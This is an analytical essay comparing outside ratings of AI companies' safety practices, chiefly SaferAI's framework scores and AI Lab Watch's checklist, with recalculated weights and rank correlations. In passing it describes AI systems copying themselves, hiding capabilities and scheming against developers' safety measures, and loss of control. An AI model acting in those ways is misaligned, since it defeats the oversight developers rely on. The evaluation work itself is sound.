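SaferAI scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that doesn't mention the subject gets 0%, and one that only mentions it gets 10%. A score of 50% means decent information with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than vague ones such as "we may consider". SaferAI weights each criterion by how much it thinks the practice matters.

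One researcher marked the first three dimensions and another marked governance. Two more then checked that all the marks were well reasoned and consistent between companies. For each of the 780 marks (65 criteria for each of twelve companies), SaferAI publishes the relevant quotations, its reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so readers can check any mark they dispute, such as Anthropic's 25% for internal audit. The reviewers were checking existing marks, and their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had scored the frameworks independently.

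### The scores

These are the results for eight of the twelve companies. G42 is an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and SaferAI helped write its framework.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
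| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| *Median of all twelve* | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| *Peer ceiling* | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The other four companies, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere, scored between 8% and 16%. The overall score is the plain average of the four dimensions:

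- Anthropic: (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25
- OpenAI: (32 + 28 + 38 + 35) / 4 = 33.25

Anthropic scores 14 points higher than OpenAI on governance and 3 points higher on risk treatment, while OpenAI leads by 6 points on risk identification and 7 on risk analysis. Without the governance dimension, Anthropic would score lower than OpenAI overall.

Much of Anthropic's governance score comes from a few unusual commitments. It is the only company of the twelve with a clear oversight body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which earned it 75%. It got 90% for letting staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, protecting them from retaliation, and promising not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. OpenAI mentioned a whistleblower policy but made no promise against retaliation, and got 25%. On risk treatment, Anthropic scored highest for how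 it tests its models and whom it tells about the results.

OpenAI was more precise about the dangers themselves. It split the risk of AI acting on its own into separate categories, such as models copying themselves or hiding what they can do. It also put numbers on one of its thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, and few companies had anything so specific. A model crosses this threshold if it helps produce a leap like the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

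Anthropic described its thresholds in words and grouped its safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASL). Version 2.2 described what the safeguards against misuse had to achieve at ASL-3, but set no such standard for ASL-4, the next level up. Similarly, OpenAI declined to define how much security against theft would be enough.

These results are disappointing for anyone who hoped that EA's influence would lead to a sharper account of catastrophic risk. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it, is among the dangers that most worry people in the movement. SaferAI's highest mark for safeguards against it was only 30%, for OpenAI, and the median was 6%. Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" that its more advanced models would be safe, but gave no plan for doing so. No company got more than 10% for its methods of finding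 kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet.

### Why one point is too small to rank on

SaferAI marks criteria in steps of 10 to 25 points, so a single borderline judgment can matter more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a scoring sheet from July 2025 that uses SaferAI's criteria, lists the weights for one dimension. The criterion for how well a company covers the risks described in published research counts for half of a group of criteria, which counts for 40% of the dimension, which in turn counts for a quarter of the total. This criterion therefore carries 5% of the overall score (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25). Raising OpenAI's mark on it from 50% to 75% would add 1.25 points to OpenAI's total and move the company into first place.

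Most criteria carry less weight. The average weight is about 1.5%, so a 25-point step is typically worth about 0.4 points, and three such steps would be enough to reverse the order. Each dimension score could also be off by up to half a point because of rounding, so the true gap could be anywhere between zero and two points.

A company's overall score can change by more than Anthropic's one-point lead even when its framework stays the same. OpenAI last updated its framework in April 2025, yet its score for risk identification rose from 27% in July 2025 to 32% in March 2026, which alone added more than a point to its overall score. Its score for classifying known risks rose from 30% to 63%. Over the same period, Meta fell from 33% to 23% on risk identification and Anthropic from 28% to 26%, though Stelling and colleagues report that only xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during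 the analysis. SaferAI may well have had good reasons for rescoring the others.

The paper is also inconsistent about OpenAI's governance score, which is 35% in the table but 39% in the discussion. The 39% apparently comes from an earlier round of marking and would raise OpenAI's average to 34.25%, the same as Anthropic's.

The gap between second and third place is much more reliable. OpenAI leads third-placed G42 by nine points, and closing that gap would take more than 20 changes of 25 points each on criteria of average weight, all in the same direction. Meta leads Google DeepMind by only one point, as small a margin as Anthropic's over OpenAI, and other ratings put Google DeepMind ahead. SaferAI's scores therefore support saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had the two most complete frameworks, but not which of the two was better.

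### The peer ceiling

SaferAI also calculates a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get if it copied the best passage on each criterion from the twelve frameworks.

The true figure is probably a little higher, because SaferAI's ceiling for risk analysis seems too low. That ceiling is 28%, the same as OpenAI's score, which would mean that no company beat OpenAI on anything in that dimension. But G42 got 90% on setting security standards for each level of danger, while OpenAI got 10%.

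By this measure, Anthropic's policy contained about two thirds of what the industry had already put in writing. Some of the largest gaps were in governance, its best dimension, where it scored 49% against a ceiling of 75%:

- G42 got 90% for a committee of managers dedicated to risk. Anthropic had none and got 0%.
- OpenAI got 90% for a standing group that advises its leaders on safety. Anthropic promised only to ask for feedback, and got 10%.
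- OpenAI and Naver each got 90% for a board committee that oversees risk. Anthropic's board receives reports but has no such committee, which earned it 25%.

None of these requires a scientific breakthrough. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the industry's weakness on governance may simply be a failure to adopt known practices. They are more forgiving about risk analysis, since good ways to measure the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet. This distinction reflects somewhat poorly on Anthropic, which could have closed its governance gaps by copying other companies.

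However, a company could reach the ceiling without becoming any safer. Anthropic, for example, could have gained 17 points by copying other companies' best paragraphs. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Companies with less capable models may find it easy to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

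The whole industry's best efforts together come to about half of what SaferAI asks for, which makes a score of 34% less bad than it looks. SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational and accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that risk managers in aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical thresholds, which AI frameworks typically lack. Airlines can estimate the chance of a crash from decades of flights, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so some of SaferAI's criteria may be out of reach for now, however careful the company.

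### What the scores leave out

The most obvious limit is that SaferAI scores promises, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. xAI's framework committed it to sharing its evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card. Outsiders can rarely check whether companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that few have done so, and that no standardised external audits exist.

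SaferAI replies that it chose practices that companies ought to document publicly. On this view, a low score is a criticism even if the company is doing good work in private, because its framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. Regulators and the public can't hold a company to safeguards it has never described. SaferAI adds that the law may narrow the gap between what companies promise and what they do. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

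This defends the low scores better than the high ones. SaferAI gave Anthropic 50% on one criterion partly for its commitment to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready, but Anthropic dropped that unilateral pledge nine months after publishing version 2.2. A company that had written "we may consider pausing" from the start would have scored lower for being more candid about its intentions. SaferAI recognises that its ratings could encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

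SaferAI also checks whether a commitment exists, without judging its quality. A company can score well for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model never reaches it. It can also promise an outside audit and then hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. SaferAI reasonably replies that it lacks the internal documents and data on safeguard effectiveness needed to judge quality, but this reply concedes the limitation rather than rebutting it.

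Anthropic, for example, earned its 75% because its policy gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a role. The company consults the trustees about changes to the policy and sends them its safety reports. SaferAI's score doesn't depend on how much power the trustees have in a dispute.

Press coverage can blur the difference between describing a measure and carrying it out. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) states that a score of 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary fashion. SaferAI's own scale contributes to this confusion by describing 75% as a level where "implementation appears thorough", although the researchers have only read the policy.

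Finally, the marking involves judgement. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree about whether a company has "partially addressed" (25%) or "moderately addressed" (50%) a criterion. They say several researchers reviewed every mark and discussed them until little disagreement remained. When a company changed its framework, they marked the affected criteria again and rechecked the other companies for consistency. They also published all their reasoning so that readers can reach their own conclusions. This makes errors easier to find, but the marks still aren't precise enough to separate first place from second.

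### A policy that Anthropic has replaced

SaferAI's March scores cover version 2.2 of the RSP, which Anthropic published in May 2025, because SaferAI had finished its assessment by the time version 3 came out in February 2026. Karnofsky, the most prominent EA figure on Anthropic's staff, led the rewrite for version 3, so the scores aren't evidence for or against his work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July and looks very different. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry, has long sections on regular risk reports and outside review of them, and moves its notes on the AI Safety Levels to an appendix.

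SaferAI's score for the new policy is hard to predict. The loss of the pause commitment should lower it, but version 3.2 required a risk report every three to six months, including an account of how Anthropic's models might cause harm, and SaferAI gives credit for that kind of analysis. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which SaferAI left out because the RSP was more comprehensive. The framework defines large-scale harm numerically, for example as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. SaferAI gave xAI 50% on one criterion for a similar definition. But neither document sets out measures for spotting new kinds of risk before a release, according to the Future of Life Institute, so Anthropic would probably still score badly on that.

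The scores for Google DeepMind and Meta are also out of date, because both companies issued new versions of their frameworks in April 2026. OpenAI was still using its 2025 version in June.

The closest thing to a score for the newer RSP is FLI's Safety Frameworks grade, which covered version 3.2 and again put Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI. But FLI's reviewers applied their own standards rather than SaferAI's marking scheme.

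## One analyst's weighted checklist: AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch covered what companies did as well as what they promised, while SaferAI grades only their promises. Its creator, Zach Stein-Perlman, listed actions he thought AI companies should take against extreme risks and scored seven companies using public information. In July 2025 Anthropic came first with 27%, ahead of Google DeepMind with 21% and OpenAI with 17%.

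Most of Anthropic's points came from assessing risks and supporting safety research. In the three categories about preventing disasters, Anthropic and DeepMind both scored around 6%, which is too close to say who was ahead. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores are from that summer and don't cover the companies' behavior since.

### A one-person project

Stein-Perlman launched the site on 30 April 2024. It had no funding or organisation behind it, he wrote in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024). When a commenter assumed that he wanted to put pressure on the companies, he replied that the original goal had involved getting attention, but that he had realised weeks earlier that he wasn't on track to get it. He launched largely to find out from readers whether the project was worth continuing.

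He thought a more popular scorecard would need a credible organisation to run or endorse it, recognised experts to do the scoring, and criteria less focused on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). He expected someone else to build one soon. FLI published its first index about seven months later, with an expert panel and a domain for current harms.

Stein-Perlman replaced the scorecard in May 2025 and wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) that he had redone the content from scratch, so comparing the two versions can't show whether any company improved. One commenter at the 2024 launch noted that Anthropic and OpenAI looked like the least bad companies on the site. DeepMind was ahead of OpenAI by July 2025, but the new criteria alone could explain that.

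He also started a companion site about companies' dangerous-capability evaluations. Stein-Perlman's *I made a new safety scorecard* (2025) calls it roughly the only analysis of these evaluations he knew of. Both sites depended on one person's time. When he stopped updating the scorecard that September, he wrote that he might return to it or hand it to someone else. But his 2026 profile lists it as past work and gives his current job as research for longtermist philanthropy, which prioritises the long-term future.

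### What earned points

Stein-Perlman grouped his criteria into seven categories and weighted both the criteria and the categories based on how important each currently was for safety and how much signal it provided. A very important practice could therefore get a modest weight if there was little public information about it. For example, he gave protection against theft by the most capable attackers 12% and risk assessment 27%, but he didn't necessarily think the former was less than half as important.

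Security was hard to score from the start. In a comment on the 2024 launch, a reader posting as Dan H said that Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic because it had much more experience of protecting assets. Stein-Perlman had the same impression, but said it was hard to write objective criteria that would capture the difference using public information. Dan H pointed out that Google staff used physical security keys, which other companies didn't do reliably, but he wasn't sure what a good checklist would look like either.

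Stein-Perlman also had to decide how much credit a vague promise deserved. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. Dan H called this a huge commitment that the scorecard ignored. Stein-Perlman answered that the promise covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, which could be quite little by 2027. Dan H replied that OpenAI employees he had talked to treated the computing power as a real asset, and that some outside the team complained it had too much. OpenAI dissolved the team later that month, so Stein-Perlman was probably right to be cautious.

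He was similarly strict about outside testing. When another reader suggested crediting DeepMind for letting the UK's AI safety institute test a model before release, he said the institute had apparently seen only a version with its safety training and filters in place. Testers with that access can learn whether the safeguards hold, but may not find out what the model could do without them.

A checklist of actions leaves out incentives. Another commenter on the launch, posting as Linch, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI might be doing sensible things but still be in a position that was "just really bad for safety". A large technology company has other sources of revenue, and DeepMind's staff hold shares in a business whose value depends on much more than AI, so both might find it easier to accept a delay. The argument is reasonable, although a large company can also put a lot of pressure on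 its AI division to catch up with rivals.

### The scores of July 2025

These are the scores and weights as of 13 July 2025.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
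| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Weighted score** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

Risk assessment covers dangerous-capability evaluations, uplift trials and preparing to check whether a model will behave well when the stakes are high. Scheming is when an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while working around their safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman wanted companies either to prevent this reliably or to be ready to catch some schemers and safely use models that might be scheming, especially inside the company.

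Companies earn points in the category for sharing risk information by being open about incidents, risks and what their models can do, and by keeping some research on making models more capable private. The second criterion may help explain why xAI, which scored almost nothing elsewhere, got 28% here while DeepMind got only 13%.

Anthropic came first even though the checklist has no category for corporate governance, where Anthropic gets much of its lead in the FLI and SaferAI ratings.

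### Testing and research against prevention

Multiplying each score by its weight shows how many points each category contributed to the total. Stein-Perlman didn't publish this breakdown or the other recalculations below, which use his rounded scores.

| Category | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 11.88 | 7.83 | 8.64 |
| Boosting safety research | 9.52 | 7.84 | 5.18 |
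| Sharing risk information | 2.80 | 1.04 | 2.56 |
| Misuse prevention | 1.44 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Planning | 0.84 | 1.56 | 0.00 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 0.63 | 1.68 | 0.42 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| **Total** | **27.47** | **21.03** | **17.40** |

Anthropic earned 21.4 of its 27.5 points, or 78%, from risk assessment and safety research. DeepMind and OpenAI also earned about three quarters of their points from these categories. All three companies had done much more to study the dangers than to prepare for them.

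Anthropic's overall lead is fairly robust. If all seven categories had equal weight, it would score 25.6%, against 20.1% for DeepMind and 15.4% for OpenAI. Without the risk assessment and safety research categories, Anthropic would still lead DeepMind by 10.3% to 9.1%, though a few different judgements could close that gap.

The order is much less secure in the three categories about prevention: scheming, misuse and extreme security. Together they carry 45% of the weight, and keeping their relative weights gives these averages:

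- Anthropic: (21 × 3 + 12 × 12 + 12 × 3) / 45 = 5.4%
- DeepMind: (21 × 8 + 12 × 4 + 12 × 5) / 45 = 6.1%
- OpenAI: (21 × 2 + 12 × 5 + 12 × 0) / 45 = 2.3%

DeepMind ranks above Anthropic because it scored higher on scheming, the most heavily weighted of the three categories. If the categories were weighted equally, Anthropic would lead by 6.0% to 5.7%.

The scores in a later snapshot of the site, which carries the September closure notice, move Anthropic ahead of DeepMind even with the July weights. By then Stein-Perlman had raised Anthropic from 3% to 4% on scheming and from 12% to 14% on misuse, and had left DeepMind's three scores unchanged. Anthropic's average rises to 6.4%, just above DeepMind's 6.1%, and OpenAI's rises to 3.8%.

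DeepMind's lead in July was 0.7 points, and Anthropic's later lead was 0.3. Neither means much, because rounding alone could change the gap between two companies by up to a full point. Both companies were more than two points ahead of OpenAI in both snapshots.

All of these averages are very low, partly because Stein-Perlman was scoring preparation for models more capable than those of 2025. He wanted companies to be ready to prevent catastrophic misuse once their models made it possible, and to have extreme security by the time AI was greatly speeding up research. A company could have answered that it didn't need these safeguards yet.

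This answer is weak because some safeguards take years to build, and the companies weren't planning to build all of them. In a newsletter listed in Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman complained that companies' published plans for powerful AI reached only levels three to four on a five-level security scale. The fifth level, which he used as the standard in the scorecard, is protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. He also thought that companies would probably fail to follow the plans they had.

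According to another newsletter in the same listing, a company can argue that a model is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous abilities or that it would be safe even if it had them. Until about May 2025, companies relied on the first argument, which required evaluations more than safeguards. This probably explains part of the difference between the scores for risk assessment and for prevention. It also means that those scores describe companies that were only just starting to depend on their safeguards.

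### What a score of 27% means

Stein-Perlman wrote on the site, "I endorse the words more than the numbers", and called the scores on particular criteria and the weights largely judgement calls. His *What AI companies should do* (2024), a list of recommended actions, warns that the details may not be the best ones and that some actions are not fully specified.

When Stein-Perlman announced the new scorecard, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, asked why the site had so many numbers if its author didn't feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute, and that a more cautious design would leave out a lot of real information. The user habryka, who had helped design the site, added that without the numbers readers would face a huge amount of prose, and that the numbers helped them find the interesting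 parts, such as categories where the companies differed most.

Another reader, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown of each company's position but called it silly "to give a score based on guesswork". Several people disagreed, so he asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, but nobody in the thread answered.

"Guesswork" is too harsh, because readers could click on any cell to see the details behind it. But Lindström's question was a good one, since SaferAI explains what a mark of 50% means and the AI Lab Watch table has no such definition. Comparing companies within a category is fairly safe, because one person applied the same criteria to all of them. Comparing categories is riskier, because the gap between 44% on risk assessment and 3% on scheming could partly reflect a stricter standard for scheming.

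The ranking depended far more on safety research than one would expect from the weights. Scheming has the second-largest weight, but every company scored between 2% and 8% on it, so it could separate their total scores by only 1.3 points. Safety research has a smaller weight, but its scores ranged from 0% to 68%, so it could separate the totals by 9.5 points.

In the comments on Matthews' *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), an EA Forum post about AI and the movement, a sceptic doubted that the AI safety community had made much difference to interpretability research. Another commenter responded by comparing companies' AI Lab Watch ratings with the number of citations to their recent interpretability papers. But Stein-Perlman had already given companies points for publishing safety research, and Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI ranked in the same order in that category as they did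 overall. The ratings and citations were therefore likely to correlate somewhat, whatever had caused the companies to do the research.

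## Where the ratings agree and where they clash

FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch all had new scores out in the same week of July 2025, and all three ranked Anthropic first. They agreed much less on the lower ranks. Google DeepMind came second, third or fourth depending on the rater, and Meta came third, fourth or fifth.

Most of these clashes arise because the raters chose to count different things. When two raters judged the same thing, they usually agreed, but they also shared some of their evidence, so Anthropic's three first places are weaker confirmation than three separate investigations would be.

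### Three rankings from one week

AI Lab Watch (2025) dated its table 13 July. FLI and SaferAI both published on 17 July, and TIME reported SaferAI's scores from that time, which differ slightly from its March 2026 scores. Five companies appear in all three ratings.

| Company | FLI | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (1st) | 35% (1st) | 27% (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) | 17% (3rd) |
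| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (3rd) | 20% (4th) | 21% (2nd) |
| xAI | 1.23 (4th) | 18% (5th) | 3% (5th) |
| Meta | 1.06 (5th) | 22% (3rd) | 5% (4th) |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, expresses how closely two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. To calculate it, take the difference d between each company's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. For n companies:

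ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

With five companies the formula reduces to 1 − (sum of d²) / 20. None of the raters published these correlations, but they are easy to work out. Taking the companies in the order of the table:

- FLI and SaferAI: 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so ρ = 0.70
- FLI and AI Lab Watch: 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, so ρ = 0.80
- SaferAI and AI Lab Watch: 0 + 1 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 6, so ρ = 0.70

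Five companies are too few to conclude much from these figures, even though they look high. The companies can be ordered in only 120 ways, and 14 of those orders match any given ranking at 0.70 or better. Two raters who ranked at random would reach 0.70 about one time in nine and 0.80 one time in fifteen.

A single close call also moves the numbers a lot. FLI put xAI ahead of Meta by 0.17 of a grade point. If that had gone the other way, FLI's correlation with each of the other two raters would have been 0.90. (xAI did fall below Meta in FLI's Summer 2026 edition.)

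Anthropic accounts for a good part of the agreement. Without it, the correlations between the raters drop to 0.40, 0.60 and 0.40 across the other four companies. All three raters put OpenAI above both Meta and xAI, and Google DeepMind above xAI. They disagree on which ranks higher between OpenAI and DeepMind, DeepMind and Meta, and Meta and xAI.

The agreement on first place is harder to attribute to chance, since three random rankings would share a winner only one time in 25. But the rankings don't show how much Anthropic's lead varied. SaferAI put Anthropic only two points ahead of OpenAI, while AI Lab Watch gave it more than one and a half times OpenAI's score.

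### How Meta passed Google DeepMind

AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind four times Meta's score, but SaferAI rated Meta slightly higher. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to SaferAI's focus on explicit commitments. Meta's safety framework received SaferAI's highest mark for risk modelling, 41%, because it sets out scenarios for each catastrophe Meta wants to prevent and traces how events might lead to it. Meta's commitments to monitoring models after release are also more detailed than those of DeepMind, whose framework relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

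SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that Google does some good safety research but scored low because its policies contain few solid commitments. A DeepMind spokesperson replied that the ratings didn't account for all of the company's safety work. Both are right. AI Lab Watch gives credit for much of the work that SaferAI leaves out. By its rounded scores and weights, DeepMind led Meta by 16.4 points, 11.5 of which came from risk assessment and safety research.

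Grades from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) support this explanation. FLI gave DeepMind and Meta the same grade, a D+, in Safety Frameworks, the domain that covers the same ground as SaferAI's ratings. DeepMind scored higher in each of the other five domains. The two raters hardly disagree about the frameworks, but frameworks make up only a sixth of FLI's overall grade.

SaferAI's own rankings also shifted when it changed what it assessed. In October 2024, when SaferAI still considered research papers and system cards, DeepMind had twice Meta's score, according to Semafor. Meta overtook DeepMind in the round where SaferAI narrowed its scope to frameworks. Meta had also put much more of its plan in writing by then, so the narrower scope may not be the only reason.

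The other two clashes have similar explanations. AI Lab Watch rated DeepMind above OpenAI because DeepMind scored higher on safety research and planning. Without those two categories, OpenAI would lead by about half a point. FLI also ranked DeepMind higher on Existential Safety, giving it a D- and OpenAI an F. But OpenAI outscored DeepMind in FLI's governance domain, where it was the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy. AI Lab Watch had no such category.

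xAI came out ahead of Meta in FLI's index because of higher grades for governance and information sharing. xAI had also answered FLI's survey, which is itself an indicator, and Meta hadn't. AI Lab Watch agreed that xAI was better at sharing information about risks, by 28% to 0%, but gave that category a weight of only 8%.

### Anthropic in ratings of other designs

Anthropic does not come first in every outside rating. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models, using 100 indicators ranging from training data to economic effects. IBM came first with 95 points, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs, two smaller companies that sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic was apparently at the top of a middle group of seven that averaged 36, and its score had dropped five points since 2024. xAI and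 the image company Midjourney shared last place with 14.

Anthropic scored poorly on training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives it 3 points on the first 18 indicators, all of which concern data. Anthropic earned those points for describing in general terms how it acquires data, naming its web crawler and explaining how sites can opt out, and notifying users whose conversations it may train on. It withheld most of the other information as proprietary. It added that naming its licensed data sources wouldn't necessarily make its development more responsible.

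That objection has some force if the question is catastrophic risk. A company could publish a full list of its data suppliers without knowing whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. The index isn't a safety rating, so Anthropic's middling result doesn't contradict its first places elsewhere, but it does limit what anyone can claim about the company's openness. Anthropic discloses everything that OpenAI discloses, and more, except for its AI bug bounty and its policy on keeping and deleting data. It is open compared with other frontier developers, which as a group are not very open. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big companies want to avoid a low ranking but gain little from a high one.

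An older assessment was more similar to SaferAI's. In October 2023, just before the first international AI safety summit, the UK government published 42 recommended practices, and six companies released their safety policies the same day. A Cambridge research centre published *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, in which Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the list. A company got two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met, and none for the rest.

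| Company | Share of the 84 points |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Amazon | 58% |
| Meta | 48% |

DeepMind beat OpenAI by one point out of 84. Anthropic did particularly well on responsible scaling because it was the only company that had already published a policy on it, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It lost points on training data controls, where it seems to have mistakenly thought the government was asking only about user data.

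Anthropic got 82% from the Cambridge group and later, in 2026, 34% from SaferAI. The drop doesn't mean its policy became less than half as good. The two percentages can't be compared, because the Cambridge group measured companies against a list of practices the government thought they should already be following, while SaferAI measures them against safety standards in nuclear power and aviation.

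UC Berkeley's April 2026 assessment, which checked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against recommended practices for managing risk, adds little to the comparison. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports "varying levels of alignment" and a call for stronger documentation and controls, but it doesn't rank the companies, so the assessment can't count for or against Anthropic's lead. The practices presumably came from Berkeley's own *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems* describes how a Berkeley team tried out earlier guidance on one model from each of the same four companies.

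### Whether the scores measure safety

Construct validity is whether a score measures what it is named after. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers try to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. They check whether a test covers all of what it is meant to measure, agrees with measures of the same thing made by different methods, stays distinct from measures of other things, and predicts later outcomes.

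Ratings that use different methods sometimes disagree. For its Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI, 2025) gave its reviewers results from a Stanford benchmark that tests models against rules drawn from government regulations and company policies. OpenAI's model scored 0.93 and Anthropic's 0.90. Alibaba's scored 0.79, ahead of DeepMind's 0.74 and Meta's 0.71, though FLI ranked Alibaba last of eight companies overall. Both results could be correct, because a company can train a model to refuse harmful requests and still have no whistleblowing policy and no plan for controlling a more capable model. In that case, the ratings cover at least two different kinds of safety, and a high grade for one is poor evidence of the other.

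Safety is also hard to separate from disclosure. The transparency index apparently ranks the five companies above in the same order as AI Lab Watch: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI. Yet the index measures how much companies disclose, about data and energy use as well as risks, while AI Lab Watch is one analyst's ranking of how well they prepare for extreme risks. Careful companies may also be more open, or all of these ratings may partly measure how much a company writes down. Five companies are too few to tell which.

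The hardest of these checks is whether the ratings predict outcomes. Agencies that rate corporate debt can check which borrowers defaulted, but AI raters are mostly concerned with catastrophes that haven't happened, so they can't yet check their grades in the same way.

### The comparison with ESG ratings

Investors have long faced conflicting ratings of companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. MIT Sloan reported an average correlation of 0.61 among five ESG rating agencies. The AI raters agree somewhat better. In July 2025, the correlation between their scores, rather than their ranks, was 0.86 for FLI and SaferAI, 0.92 for FLI and AI Lab Watch, and 0.68 for SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, though again for only five companies.

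Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, took the ratings of six ESG agencies apart to find out why they differ. They sorted 709 indicators into a common set of categories and split the disagreement into three sources:

- **Scope:** the agencies include different things, for example when only one of them considers lobbying.
- **Measurement:** they judge the same thing differently, for example when one counts lawsuits over working conditions and another looks for a written labour policy.
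- **Weight:** they attach different importance to the same things.

Berg and colleagues found that measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement between the agencies, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. The agencies disagreed more about the facts than about priorities, so investors who attributed the disagreement to priorities alone were mostly wrong.

The AI ratings seem to have the opposite problem. There are too few companies to repeat the statistical analysis, but the published scores allow some rough checks.

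The ratings disagree on whether DeepMind or Meta ranks higher mainly because they differ in scope. DeepMind did at least as well as Meta in every FLI domain and every AI Lab Watch category, so no choice of weights in either rating would put Meta ahead. Weights do help explain the order of xAI and Meta, since information sharing counts for twice as much in FLI's index as in AI Lab Watch's.

Anthropic's first place with FLI also doesn't depend much on how the domains are weighted. In July 2025, OpenAI beat it only on Current Harms, with a B to Anthropic's B-. With the letter grades converted back into numbers, Current Harms would need almost three quarters of the total weight to put OpenAI first, if the other five domains shared the rest equally.

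Differences in how raters measure the same thing cause less disagreement here than they do among ESG ratings. On risk assessment, FLI scored Anthropic 2.5, OpenAI 2.2 and DeepMind 1.8, and AI Lab Watch ranked them in the same order, with 44%, 32% and 29%. On safety frameworks, FLI gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C and the other three companies a D+. SaferAI's scores show a similar split, with 35% and 33% for the two leaders and around 20% for the rest.

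Raters can still judge the release of model weights in opposite ways. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows companies that release their weights scoring higher than those that don't in every domain. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues marked Meta down for poor weight security and weak protection against misuse, and linked both to its policy of releasing weights. Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders study it, but it also lets anyone remove its safeguards.

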